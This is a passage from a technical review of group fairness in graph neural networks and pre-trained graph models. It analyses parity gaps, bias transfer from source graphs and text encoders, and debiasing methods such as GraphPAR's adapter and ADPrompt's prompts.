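On Pokec-n, the three GCNs have almost the same accuracy (70.1%, 70.2% and 69.7%), but their parity gaps range from 1.7 to 7.8 points. This spread is larger than any difference between a pre-trained model and the GCN on either Pokec graph. All four classifiers in the 50-shot experiment would look fairer than supervised training if compared with the GCN that has the largest parity gap, but three of the four would look less fair if compared with the one that has the smallest.

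Some of the variation may come from different splits and stopping rules, and perhaps from different labels. *FairSample* (2024) describes the Pokec task as predicting whether a user is a student, while most papers describe it as predicting the user's working field.

More recent results show no consistent advantage for either kind of training. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, which pre-trains models on other graphs, the parity gaps by education among crowd workers were 1.2, 6.6 and 9.0 points for three supervised models, and 1.1 and 9.7 points for two self-supervised ones. The gaps differed far more among models trained the same way than between the two kinds of training.

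Two older studies found self-supervised models to be fairer, but by different measures of fairness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Structural Fairness in Graph Contrastive Learning*, found that contrastive pre-training reduced the tendency of GCNs to perform worse for nodes with few links. They argue that it pulls members of a community together and pushes communities apart, which moves poorly connected nodes away from the boundaries where mistakes are likely. If the communities are regions, the same process could make predictions less fair by region, because clearer communities make it easier for a classifier to infer where people live.

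Outside graph learning, Yfantidou (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, found that self-supervision improved fairness by up to 30% with little loss of performance. She hypothesized that representations learned without labels are more generic and therefore less biased. Fairness in that study means equal performance across demographic groups, and a model can meet that standard while still having a large parity gap.

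### One graph for pre-training and the task

Better baselines and more runs would still leave a problem with the design of both main experiments. Let $\Delta(\theta;\,G,Y)$ be the parity gap of a classifier that uses an encoder with weights $\theta$ on graph $G$ and learns from labels $Y$. The comparison with the GCN is between

$$\Delta\big(\theta_{\text{pre}}(G);\,G,Y\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta\big(\theta_{\text{sup}}(G,Y);\,G,Y\big)$$

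The graph is used both to train the weights and as the input they process when the model makes predictions. If GCA has a parity gap of 7.7 points on Pokec-z, some of that gap may come from what the encoder learned about region during pre-training. But the profiles and friendships the encoder receives during the task also reveal region, whatever the weights. The labels may also differ between regions.

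Zhang and colleagues ask whether pre-trained graph models "inherit bias from graphs", as language models inherit it from their training text. When pre-training and adaptation use the same graph, the model cannot inherit bias from any other graph.

Comparison with the supervised GCN does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the GCN differs from a frozen pre-trained encoder in two ways. It has no label-free objective, and the labels adjust all of its weights instead of only the classifier's. If a frozen encoder with random weights had the same 7.7-point gap as GCA on Pokec-z, GCA's excess over the GCN would come from freezing the encoder, not from pre-training.

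| Experiment | Effect it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Freeze an encoder with random weights and train the same classifier | What pre-training adds to message passing |
| Pre-train on a copy of the graph with links that ignore region, then adapt on the original | Bias that the encoder learns from links |
| Pre-train on one graph and adapt on another | Bias that carries over in the weights |
| Choose a task whose label is equally common in both groups | The part of the gap that reflects label rates |
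| Set thresholds so that all models accept the same share of people | Differences that do not come from leniency |

A researcher could run another test on existing Pokec data by measuring the gaps by region and by gender with the same encoder. *FairSample* reports that 95% to 96% of Pokec's links join users in the same region group, but only 46% to 47% join users of the same gender. If half of random pairs share a gender, knowing gender reduces the loss in predicting links by less than 0.001 nats, far less than knowing region does.

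If learning to predict links makes a model unfair, EdgePred's disparity should exceed the GCN's by more for region than for gender. To test this, a researcher would first have to delete region and gender from the profiles, because *FairSample* includes both as features.

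## Bias carried over from other graphs or from text

A graph foundation model trains on one collection of graphs and makes predictions on another, so it could introduce bias that the new graph does not contain. During training, the model learns to emphasise some features and discard others, and it could do the same on the new graph.

For example, suppose friendships in a source graph follow region, and football posts are a proxy for region. Pre-training on links leads the encoder to double the football-post feature. A developer then freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on a target graph, where the feature has a variance of 1 before doubling. With plenty of labels and no penalty on large weights, the classifier halves its weight on the doubled feature, so the predictions are the same as without doubling. But with a ridge penalty of 1, the classifier keeps 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of its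 unpenalized reliance on football posts, instead of 1/(1 + 1) = 50% without doubling. If football posts help predict the label, pre-training on the source graph has therefore made the predictions depend more on region.

Discarding features can do more lasting harm. If pre-training keeps the proxy but drops a feature that predicts the label equally well in both regions, no classifier on top of the frozen encoder can recover that feature.

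In either case, the features must mean the same thing in both graphs. A count of football posts has no counterpart in a graph of bank clients. One solution is to describe every node in words and use a language model to turn the words into vectors, but the language model may introduce its own bias.

### An experiment that varies only the source graph

To show that bias travels between graphs, a researcher would have to change the source graph and nothing else. Let $G_{0.9}$ and $G_{0.5}$ be two source graphs with the same people, profiles and number of links per person, in which 90% and 50% of links stay within a group. The researcher pre-trains an encoder on each, adapts both to the same target graph $G_t$ with the same labels $Y_t$, and compares the average parity gaps over many runs:

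$$T=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\theta_{\text{pre}}(G_{0.9});\,G_t,Y_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\theta_{\text{pre}}(G_{0.5});\,G_t,Y_t)\big]$$

The target's profiles, links and labels affect both terms equally, so a positive $T$ would mean that homophily in the source made the predictions less fair. A second version would keep the source's links fixed and change how strongly its features correlate with the group. In both versions, the researcher should delete the sensitive column from every graph and keep the sign of each gap, because absolute values don't show which group a model favours.

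No such experiment appears to have been published. It would not be especially hard to run, since Marey and colleagues have released their graph generator and the graphs it produced. The generator can also hold homophily constant while varying other aspects of the structure, so a researcher could test whether an unequal share of hubs carries over separately from homophily. Qian and colleagues' synthetic graphs, which come with features, are another possible starting point.

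The experiment would need more than the five runs per source graph that are usual in this field. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the parity gaps of pre-trained models on Pokec-z had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points between runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect requires about 16 runs per source graph. With five runs, the effect would have to be about 4 points for the same chance of detection.

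### One corpus for seven models

GRL-Safety, a benchmark from Guo and colleagues, comes closest to providing evidence on graph foundation models. It compares twelve methods on 25 graphs. Two learn from links alone, three are supervised, two are self-supervised and five are foundation models. The self-supervised and foundation models all pre-train on the same nine datasets: three citation networks, a network of Wikipedia articles, two knowledge graphs and three collections of molecular graphs.

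Only one of the 25 graphs, Tolokers, has a demographic test. It is a network of 11,758 crowd workers, where the task is to predict who will be banned and the sensitive attribute is whether a worker has a higher education. Guo and colleagues do not say whether each worker's text description mentions education. Tolokers is not in the pre-training corpus, so pre-training and the task use different graphs. The table gives demographic results, in percentage points, for the eight methods that have them. The AUC gap is the difference between the two education groups in how well a model ranks banned workers above others.

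| Model | Training | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Supervised | 74.8 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| GAT | Supervised | 70.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GraphSAGE | Supervised | 75.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| BGRL | Self-supervised | 80.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| GraphMAE | Self-supervised | 68.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.7 |
| GFT | Foundation | 72.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
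| GIT | Foundation | 76.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| UniGraph2 | Foundation | 69.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 9.1 |

The foundation models have the smallest average parity gap, at 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 for the supervised models and 5.4 for the self-supervised ones. But the four models with gaps below 3 points are also the four worst at ranking workers, and their gaps are probably small because they hardly ever predict a ban.

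Accuracy figures from another part of the benchmark support this. GraphMAE classifies 78.16% of workers correctly in each of five runs, the same score a model would get by predicting that nobody will be banned. GFT and GAT score almost the same. A model that never predicted a ban would have a parity gap of zero, but GraphMAE's is 1.1, so the two sets of results may come from different runs. GraphMAE can't be predicting many bans in either set.

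The AUC gap is the better comparison here because it does not depend on how readily a model predicts a ban. It averages 10.5 points for the supervised models, 10.0 for the self-supervised ones and 11.5 for the foundation models. All eight models rank workers noticeably more accurately in one education group than in the other, and the kind of training makes little difference.

BGRL and the GCN are the most informative pair to compare because both have two layers of 768 units. BGRL's AUC is almost 6 points higher, while its parity gap is only 0.6 points larger, which is within one standard error. Pre-training on papers, facts and molecules may therefore have made the predictions more accurate without making them much less fair. However, the two models also differ in their learning rates and other settings, which could explain some of these differences.

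This corpus is unlikely to carry much bias about education, because molecular graphs contain no information about schooling and none of the nine sources is a social network. All the pre-trained models also use the same corpus, so the benchmark can't show how a different one would have changed the results. BGRL and GraphMAE can also train for up to 500 epochs on the target graph after at most 50 epochs of pre-training, so training on the target's labels could easily override what the encoder learned earlier.

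Guo and colleagues also compare accuracy for the best-connected and least-connected fifths of nodes. On Tolokers, several models are about 11 points less accurate for the best-connected workers than for the least-connected. Predicting that nobody will be banned gives the same difference, because well-connected workers are banned more often. On most of the other graphs where all twelve methods appear in the main comparison, accuracy is higher for well-connected nodes, by an amount that varies with the graph and the method.

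### Text as a second source of bias

In a text-attributed graph, each node has text, such as a profile or a product description. A language model turns the text into a vector, which the graph model uses as the node's features. GRL-Safety uses Sentence-BERT for this, which gives each node a vector of 768 numbers. The supervised models receive these vectors too, so they also depend on pre-training, but on text rather than graphs. Comparing the supervised models with graph foundation models therefore can't reveal any bias that they all get from Sentence-BERT.

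A person's text may contain information that reveals their group, such as the name of their home town, whichever encoder the developer chooses. A language model can make this information much easier to use because it has learned from other text which words go together.

Suppose a developer has labels for 100 users, 50 of them northerners, and each of twenty northern town names appears in 1% of northern profiles. If the features are word counts, each name has a 60% chance of appearing in none of the labelled profiles, so a classifier can learn very little from it. A language model may already give all twenty names similar vectors, because the towns appear in similar contexts in its training text. About ten of the labelled northern profiles then share a feature that the classifier can use. If northerners are labelled positive more often, it can learn to favour people who mention northern towns,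 including towns that none of the labelled users mentioned. Message passing can strengthen the signal by averaging it over friends.

A researcher could measure this effect by encoding the same profiles once with word counts and once with a language model, then comparing the parity gaps at equal acceptance rates. The Occupation dataset would suit this test. Its averaged tweet embeddings gave a parity gap of 21.4 points without any links, but nobody knows how much of that gap depends on the language model that produced the embeddings.

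Fine-tuning the language model can also add bias. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text-Attributed Graph Representation Learning*, describe their work as the first on fairness in text-attributed graphs. They report that language models tend to overfit to homophily when fine-tuned on a downstream task. A plausible reason is that when linked people mostly share a group, the model can quickly learn which texts belong together from wording that reveals the group. The language model might then exaggerate group differences before the graph model does any averaging.

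FairTAG, the proposed remedy, has two stages. The first reduces overfitting to homophily. The second selects anchor nodes and changes how the language model treats connections in the subgraphs around them. It does this through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some outputs over others. Developers can combine FairTAG with methods that make the graph model itself fairer.

Luo and colleagues support the approach with experiments and ablations. They find that the language model learns bias during fine-tuning, from the links of the graph where it will be used. This shows that the text encoder can be a source of unfairness, but it does not show that stereotypes from the encoder's original training text reach the predictions.

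### When the graph changes between training and use

Even without self-supervised pre-training, a model can learn from one graph and make predictions on another. *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job recommender that trains on a social network in one state and then recommends jobs in another. A model that seems fair in the first state may not be fair in the second, where friendships may follow race more closely.

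Their theory measures how unbalanced people's neighbourhoods are. If $p_i$ is the share of person $i$'s neighbourhood that belongs to their own group and $q_i$ is the rest, counting the person as part of the neighbourhood, then the imbalance is

$$u_i=|p_i-q_i|$$

This is essentially the factor $|2r-1|$ from the averaging model.

Li and colleagues also try to bound how much less fair a model can become on a new graph. Their fairness measure, equalised odds, averages the groups' differences in true positive and true negative rates. For each combination of group $g$ and label $y$, they find the person in the new graph whose vector lies furthest from anyone in the same category in the old graph, and call that distance $\epsilon_{g,y}$. The bound is

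$$\Delta_{\text{new}}-\Delta_{\text{old}}\le L\sum_{g,y}\epsilon_{g,y}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the classifier's output can change. The idea is that if everyone in the new graph resembles someone in the old one, the classifier should treat the two populations alike.

As stated, the bound is wrong because it doesn't account for the mix of people in each graph, and similar vectors are useful only if that mix is similar too. Suppose the classifier is right about 90 of the 100 northerners with positive labels in the old graph. If all such northerners in the new graph have the same vectors as the ten it gets wrong, every distance is zero, but the classifier's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 0%. The equalised odds gap could then grow by 45 points, even though the theorem allows no increase.

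Li and colleagues divided the bail graph into communities, trained models on one and tested them on four others. They also trained models on Pokec-z and tested them on Pokec-n. The training was supervised, and the inputs included the sensitive attribute (race for bail, region for Pokec). Their own method, FatraGNN, trains against an adversary trained to identify the group. It also generates graphs with more unbalanced neighbourhoods and larger feature differences between groups, and aligns these graphs' representations with those of the training graph. The table gives accuracy and the parity gap.

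| Test graph | Network without links | GCN | FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, community 1 | 70.5 / 4.8 | 72.9 / 4.6 | 74.6 / 1.1 |
| Bail, community 2 | 64.3 / 8.4 | 69.9 / 6.9 | 70.5 / 0.2 |
| Bail, community 3 | 60.8 / 9.8 | 68.6 / 12.7 | 71.7 / 5.0 |
| Bail, community 4 | 63.1 / 4.5 | 69.4 / 4.5 | 72.6 / 2.5 |
| Pokec-n | 52.7 / 4.9 | 54.8 / 7.4 | 62.0 / 1.3 |

The GCN was trained on the same community each time, yet its parity gap in the bail graph ranged from 4.5 to 12.7 points. The gap also varied for the network that didn't use links, so links can't be the only cause of the variation. A fairness test on the training graph therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave on other graphs.

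The Pokec result is harder to interpret. The GCN is only about 4 points more accurate than giving everyone the most common label, whereas GCNs trained on Pokec-n itself reach about 70%. Unlike race in the bail communities, region also means something different in the two graphs, because each contains users from two regions of its own province. The model receives region as a 0 or a 1, so it applies what it learned about a region in Pokec-z to an unrelated region in Pokec-n with the same code.

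Some of the published figures also look wrong. FatraGNN's average gap of 0.15 points in the second bail community has a reported spread of 0.79 over five runs, but five non-negative numbers with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.34. NIFTY's gaps in the four communities are 7.21, 3.21, 6.21 and 3.21, all with a spread of 4.54. Independent tests would almost never agree so closely after the decimal point. FatraGNN's reported advantage over rival methods needs replication.

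In a further test, Li and colleagues changed the links in two of the target communities and kept the training community fixed. Most models were fairest when neighbourhoods were balanced and became less fair as the imbalance grew in either direction, which confirms that the target's links matter. To show transfer, an experiment would instead have to change the training community's links and keep the target fixed.

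Later methods mostly build on the idea of preparing a model for graphs it has not seen. *DANCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates difficult but unbiased graphs instead of biased ones. *AuCoGNN* (2025) automates the generation and adds a contrastive objective to align the groups.

*CELL*, a method from 2026, addresses a more practical problem: developers often don't know people's sensitive attributes in the target graph. It learns from a source graph that has both task labels and sensitive attributes, using one encoder for sensitive factors and another for factors that help with the task. Training minimises the information the two share. The method estimates the task labels and sensitive attributes in the target graph, and uses a set of links between the two graphs to help align them. In experiments on real and synthetic data, it beat strong baselines on accuracy and fairness.

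The guesses about sensitive attributes may be a weakness because wrong guesses can make the parity gap look smaller than it is. If the groups are equally large and each guess is right with probability $a$, regardless of the prediction, the gap between the guessed groups is $2a-1$ times the real one. With 75% of guesses correct, a real gap of 10 points would look like 5. The guesses are likely to be worst when the proxies change between graphs, which is also when fairness is hardest to predict.

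### What happens in language and vision models

Researchers have studied bias transfer more directly outside graph learning. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarises this work, most of it on language models, and concludes that biases tend to carry over from a pre-trained model to models fine-tuned from it. It also recommends reducing bias before fine-tuning.

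Two studies differ on how much bias from pre-training matters after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues (2022) found that biases in pre-trained image models can survive fine-tuning even when the target data have been explicitly debiased. Steed and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in language models before fine-tuning did little to make two text classifiers fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the final disparities better. But pre-training still mattered in their experiments, because simple changes to the fine-tuning data did not help much either.

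A simple model can produce both results. Let $w_0$ be the weight that a pre-trained linear model puts on the group, $w^*$ the weight that would best fit the target labels, and $v$ the variance of the group signal in the target's training data. If the signal is uncorrelated with the other features, then after $k$ steps of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, the weight is

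$$w_k=w^*+(1-\eta v)^k\,(w_0-w^*)$$

The next table compares a model that starts with no weight on the group with one that starts with a weight of 0.5. Both train for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Group signal in the target data | Best weight for the labels | Final weight, starting from 0 | Final weight, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($v=1$) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Strong ($v=1$) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
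| Weak ($v=0.01$) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Weak ($v=0.01$) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

When the signal is strong in the target data, fine-tuning replaces the inherited weight with one determined by the labels, much as Steed and colleagues found. When the signal is weak, fine-tuning hardly changes the inherited weight. Debiasing the labels makes the best weight zero but does not remove the inherited one, so the bias would reappear once the model was applied to people for whom the signal was strong. This is closer to what Salman and colleagues found.

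The studies also changed different things. Steed and colleagues reduced the measurable bias inside a language model, which may lower a stereotype score without removing the information a classifier later uses. A small effect from debiasing is therefore weaker evidence against transfer than it appears.

If graph models behave in the same way, bias from a source graph is most likely to matter when a developer freezes the encoder, or fine-tunes it briefly on a small target graph where the group signal is weak. With long fine-tuning on a graph like Pokec, where region affects almost every neighbourhood, the target data would probably determine how biased the predictions are. In either case, knowing something about the people a model will serve may help. The same survey describes work by Álvarez and colleagues (2023) in which training decision trees with partial information about the target population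 could improve performance and reduce the risk of unfair classifications.

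## Blocking the signal during adaptation

Suppressing the group information in a representation tests whether that information causes unfair predictions, which comparing finished models can't show. If the encoder stays frozen and weakening the group signal shrinks the gap between groups, the signal was contributing to the gap. The test covers only the step from representation to prediction, so a smaller gap doesn't show that pre-training created the signal.

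Two methods come close to this test. GraphPAR, from Zhang and colleagues, trains an adapter on top of a frozen encoder. ADPrompt, from Yang and colleagues, trains prompts that change the encoder's inputs and messages.

### The case for waiting, and its cost

One encoder can serve several tasks with different sensitive attributes. A lender may need decisions that don't depend on age, while a pension provider needs age but must avoid gender. Removing an attribute during pre-training removes it for every later user. An adapter or a prompt leaves the encoder unchanged, so each user can train their own to block the attributes that are sensitive for their task.

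This is the main argument for debiasing during adaptation, but neither team tested it. Both used a single sensitive attribute for each dataset, so they never showed one encoder serving two tasks with different attributes.

The drawback is that developers must know the sensitive attribute for at least some people. GraphPAR uses it only to estimate the sensitive direction α, the difference between the groups' mean vectors, and not in its training loss or predictions. But a good estimate of α can require many people whose attribute is known. For example, vectors might have 128 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and α might have a length of 2. With 50 known people per group, sampling error would add a random vector of length about 2.3, and the estimate would point almost 50 degrees away from the true direction. With 5,000 per group, the angle would be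 about 6 degrees.

To compute its loss, ADPrompt needs the sensitive attribute of every person in the graph, including those in the test set, even in experiments with only 50 labelled people per class. The reported gaps between groups may therefore be smaller than they would be for people whose group the developer doesn't know.

### When the attribute is missing

Lenders and employers often don't know people's sensitive attributes, because people withhold them or the law restricts their collection. Several recent methods try to work without this information. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers the attribute with a variational autoencoder, a model that explains data through hidden variables. A penalty keeps the hidden variables independent of the task labels, so that the model doesn't infer someone's race from whether they got a loan. A graph neural network splits each representation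 into parts, then masks the part it identifies as revealing the inferred attribute.

A model trained without a separate pre-training stage, and with the sensitive attribute removed from its training and validation data, had a parity gap of 3.6 points on Credit, compared with 11.7 for a plain GCN. Its accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the GCN. The gap fell from 7.5 to 2.8 points on Pokec-z and from 8.4 to 2.8 on Pokec-n.

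It is unclear how the autoencoder finds the right groups. In Pokec, region shapes friendships so strongly that a model dividing users into two groups might well separate them by region. But in Credit, age barely affects the links, and a model without age data has no way to identify which of many possible divisions is the one by age. *fairGNN-WOD* itself raises this objection to an earlier method.

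Other methods assume the attribute is known for some people. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) uses the known values to build proxies for the rest, adjusts each person's influence on training according to the model's confidence, and derives upper bounds on group unfairness. *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a new optimisation strategy.

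*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing the sensitive attribute because wrong guesses can make a fairness constraint useless or harmful. It first exaggerates a model's bias by training the model on the people it is most confident about. It then trains a new model, giving extra weight to people the biased model misclassified, especially those whose loss changes most when their features change slightly. The method does not take the sensitive attribute as an input and does not use pre-training.

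On Credit, without the first stage, the GCN's parity gap fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%. But judging by the F1 scores, the share of clients approved rose from about 69% to 80%, so part of the improvement probably comes from approving more clients. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

A developer could also use guessed attributes with GraphPAR. Random errors in the guesses would shrink the estimate of α by the same factor as they shrink a parity gap between guessed groups, but they wouldn't change its direction, so a wider range of shifts could compensate. Real errors can also change its direction. For example, a model that guesses region from football posts will misclassify southerners who love football, which shifts the estimate towards football and away from other regional differences.

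### How GraphPAR trains its adapter

GraphPAR starts by computing everyone's vector with the frozen encoder. It then estimates α and creates variants of each vector by moving it along that direction:

$$\mathcal{S}_i=\{\,h_i+t\alpha \;:\; |t|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

By default, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and training uses 20 random variants per person. Each variant is meant to describe the same person with a little more or less of whatever distinguishes the groups. In the earlier example with $\alpha=(0.2,\,1.0)$, someone at $(0.3,\,-0.2)$ moves to $(0.2,\,-0.7)$ when $t=-0.5$. A classifier with weights $(1,\,0.3)$ and a threshold of zero would accept the original, which scores 0.24, and reject the variant, which scores −0.01.

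Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to train the adapter $g$ and classifier $d$ so that such changes matter less. Random augmentation (RandAT) requires the model to predict the same label for every variant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RandAT}}=\mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell\big(d(g(h_i+t\alpha)),\,y_i\big)\big],\qquad t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The alternative, MinMax, trains the classifier only on original vectors but penalises the adapter for the variant that changes its output most:

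$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(d(g(h_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{h'\in\mathcal{S}_i}\big\lVert g(h_i)-g(h')\big\rVert$$

The default weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

A linear model shows how the two differ. With squared error and weights $w$ applied directly to the vectors, averaging the RandAT loss over $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[(y-w^\top h-t\,w^\top\alpha)^2\big]=(y-w^\top h)^2+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,(w^\top\alpha)^2$$

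because $t$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$. RandAT therefore penalises $w^\top\alpha$, which is exactly the gap between the groups' mean scores. With the default range, though, the penalty is weak. Suppose one coordinate contains only group membership, the groups are equally large and the other coordinates are unrelated to it. The classifier then keeps $1/(1+4\epsilon^2/3)$, or 75%, of the weight it would otherwise put on the group. Even with $\epsilon=1$, it keeps 43%.

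For MinMax with a linear adapter $B$, the largest change in output is $\epsilon\lVert B\alpha\rVert$, so the penalty is proportional to the length of the sensitive direction after the adapter. Because the penalty uses the length rather than its square, its gradient doesn't weaken as the direction gets shorter. Training can therefore shrink the length to zero, provided that group membership isn't too useful for predicting the labels.

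MinMax also has a loophole. An adapter could reduce the penalty by 99% by dividing every vector by 100, and the classifier could then multiply its weights by 100 to make the same predictions. The results below suggest that, in practice, training does more than shrink the vectors.

Both schemes assume that moving along α leaves information about the task unchanged. This assumption fails when the groups have different label rates, and the debiased model can then lose accuracy.

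### What the adapter did to the gaps

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphPAR in the same set-up as their comparison with the GCN. They used one graph for both pre-training and the task, and the inputs for Credit probably included age. The table gives the average parity gap over five runs and the change in accuracy with MinMax, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Encoder | Gap without debiasing | Gap with RandAT | Gap with MinMax | Accuracy change with MinMax |
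|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | DGI | 7.87 | 5.93 | 3.81 | −1.35 |
| Credit | EdgePred | 7.89 | 6.36 | 5.10 | −1.13 |
| Credit | GCA | 8.56 | 5.51 | 4.90 | −1.54 |
| Income | DGI | 23.07 | 15.43 | 8.75 | −1.33 |
| Income | EdgePred | 29.73 | 23.51 | 11.68 | −0.09 |
| Income | GCA | 21.52 | 16.72 | 9.92 | +0.44 |
| Pokec-z | DGI | 4.69 | 1.90 | 1.64 | +0.45 |
| Pokec-z | EdgePred | 6.00 | 1.99 | 1.45 | +0.18 |
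| Pokec-z | GCA | 7.68 | 4.23 | 2.33 | −1.04 |
| Pokec-n | DGI | 3.58 | 1.19 | 1.73 | −0.15 |
| Pokec-n | EdgePred | 2.48 | 1.79 | 1.28 | +0.50 |
| Pokec-n | GCA | 2.90 | 2.35 | 1.41 | +0.26 |

Both schemes reduced the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap in all 12 cases. MinMax usually reduced them more, as expected from the linear analysis, and cut the average parity gap by more than half. It never lowered accuracy by more than 1.54 points. On Income, the reductions with MinMax were 3.6 to 5.4 standard errors. On Pokec-n, no single reduction in the parity gap was clearly larger than expected by chance, but the gap fell in every case.

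Leniency doesn't explain the MinMax results. By the earlier calculation from accuracy and F1, MinMax lowered the share of Credit clients approved from about 81% without debiasing to 77% with DGI, from 69% to 66% with EdgePred, and from 80% to 76% with GCA. Stricter decisions would tend to widen the gap on this dataset, yet it narrowed. If the F1 scores on Income are also for the positive class, MinMax changed the share of positive predictions there by less than two percentage points. RandAT with DGI did become more lenient on Credit, approving about 85% of clients.

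This is the best evidence so far that classifiers on frozen graph encoders use the group signal and that their use of it widens the gaps. The evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had tried vectors at other angles to α when they trained the adapter, not only when they tested a probe. If moving vectors the same distance in a random direction also shrank the gaps, the improvement would come from a general effect of the training, such as less overfitting. They also didn't probe the adapter's output, so we don't know how much group information remained.

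GraphPAR's advantage over FairGNN, which trains on labels against an adversary, depends on the dataset. FairGNN had parity gaps of 1.9 points on Pokec-z and 1.4 on Pokec-n, about the same as GraphPAR with MinMax. On Credit and Income, FairGNN's gaps were 9.2 and 15.4 points, considerably larger than GraphPAR's.

### A certificate for individual predictions

GraphPAR can also certify that a person's prediction stays the same anywhere within a range along α. It does this by comparing two distances in the adapter's output space.

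To find out how far the output can move, Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed version of the adapter. It adds random noise to a vector many times and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the adapter's outputs. An existing theorem gives an upper bound $d_{cs}$ on how far the centre can move when the input moves by up to $\epsilon\lVert\alpha\rVert$.

The other distance shows how far a vector can move before the classifier's answer might change. A smoothed classifier adds noise to the adapter's output and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, and any other answer at most $p_B$, then it stays the same within a radius of

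$$d_{rs}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. When $d_{cs}<d_{rs}$, every permitted shift stays inside the region with a constant answer, and the prediction is certified. Both distances come from random samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

For example, suppose the output can move by at most 0.4 and $\sigma$ is 1. If 90% of noisy copies of one applicant are classified as "approve" and 10% as "reject", the radius is 1.28, which is larger than 0.4, so the prediction is certified. If the split is 60% to 40%, the radius is only 0.25, and the prediction isn't certified. Shrinking every vector, the loophole in MinMax, doesn't make predictions easier to certify, because it also brings the classifier's boundary closer.

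The next table shows the percentage of people with certified predictions when the encoder is DGI.

| Dataset | Without debiasing | RandAT | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 27.63 | 37.05 | 89.59 |
| Income | 0.02 | 0.94 | 81.01 |
| Pokec-z | 1.47 | 10.99 | 94.51 |
| Pokec-n | 0.70 | 0.52 | 77.97 |

MinMax certifies between 78% and 96% of people across all three encoders, which is a large improvement. Both distances are cautious bounds, so a prediction may stay the same even if its certificate fails. The 1.47% on Pokec-z therefore doesn't imply that moving along α would reverse the other 98.53% of predictions.

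Zhang and colleagues describe a person's gender gradually changing from male to female while the prediction stays constant, but with the default range of 0.5, the certificate covers only half the distance between the group means. For example, someone at the average for northerners would move only to the midpoint between the northern and southern averages.

Even a classifier that only detects the group could keep its answer constant for many people over that range. Suppose that northerners average +1 and southerners −1 on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier accepts everyone above zero. Moving by half of α changes the coordinate by 1, so the answer stays the same for the 52% of people who are further than 1 from zero, even though the classifier has a parity gap of 68 points. If the range covered the full distance of 2 between the means, the share would fall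 to 16%. Accounting for the slack in the two bounds would lower both shares.

The certificate also doesn't cover any group information that isn't along α. In the earlier example with southerners at −3 and +3, α is zero on that coordinate, so every prediction could pass despite a 50-point parity gap.

The certified share and the parity gap measure different things. On Pokec-n with DGI, RandAT had the smallest parity gap of the three options but certified the fewest people, even fewer than the model without debiasing. The two measures also come from different models, because certificates apply only to the smoothed versions, and Zhang and colleagues don't report parity gaps for those. With MinMax, the smoothed versions are up to 3.6 points less accurate than the ordinary ones.

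### Prompts that hide the group

Unlike an adapter, a graph prompt can act before message passing mixes a person's features with those of their friends. *Fairness-aware Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called FPrompt. Yang and colleagues describe the paper as the only previous study of fairness in graph prompting. According to them, FPrompt combines a fixed prompt that represents the sensitive groups with a trainable prompt that adapts the encoder to the task. The prompts generate counterfactual data and guide how the encoder combines information from neighbours.

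Yang and colleagues criticise such methods for treating everyone in a group alike and for adding or deleting links, which can destroy useful structure. Their method, ADPrompt, keeps every link and computes separate changes for each person and each message.

It begins with a feature gate, which multiplies each of a person's features by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x_i=m_i\odot x_i,\qquad m_i=\mathrm{sig}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_iU_1)\,U_2\big)$$

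The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own multiplier. A small network with weights $U_1$ and $U_2$ computes the multipliers from the person's profile. Everyone shares this network because most people have no task labels for training a gate of their own.

At each layer, ADPrompt then corrects every message. Person $i$ receives $\tilde h_j+e_{ij}$ from friend $j$ instead of $\tilde h_j$, where

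$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big([\tilde h_i\,\Vert\,\tilde h_j]\,W_1\big)\,W_2$$

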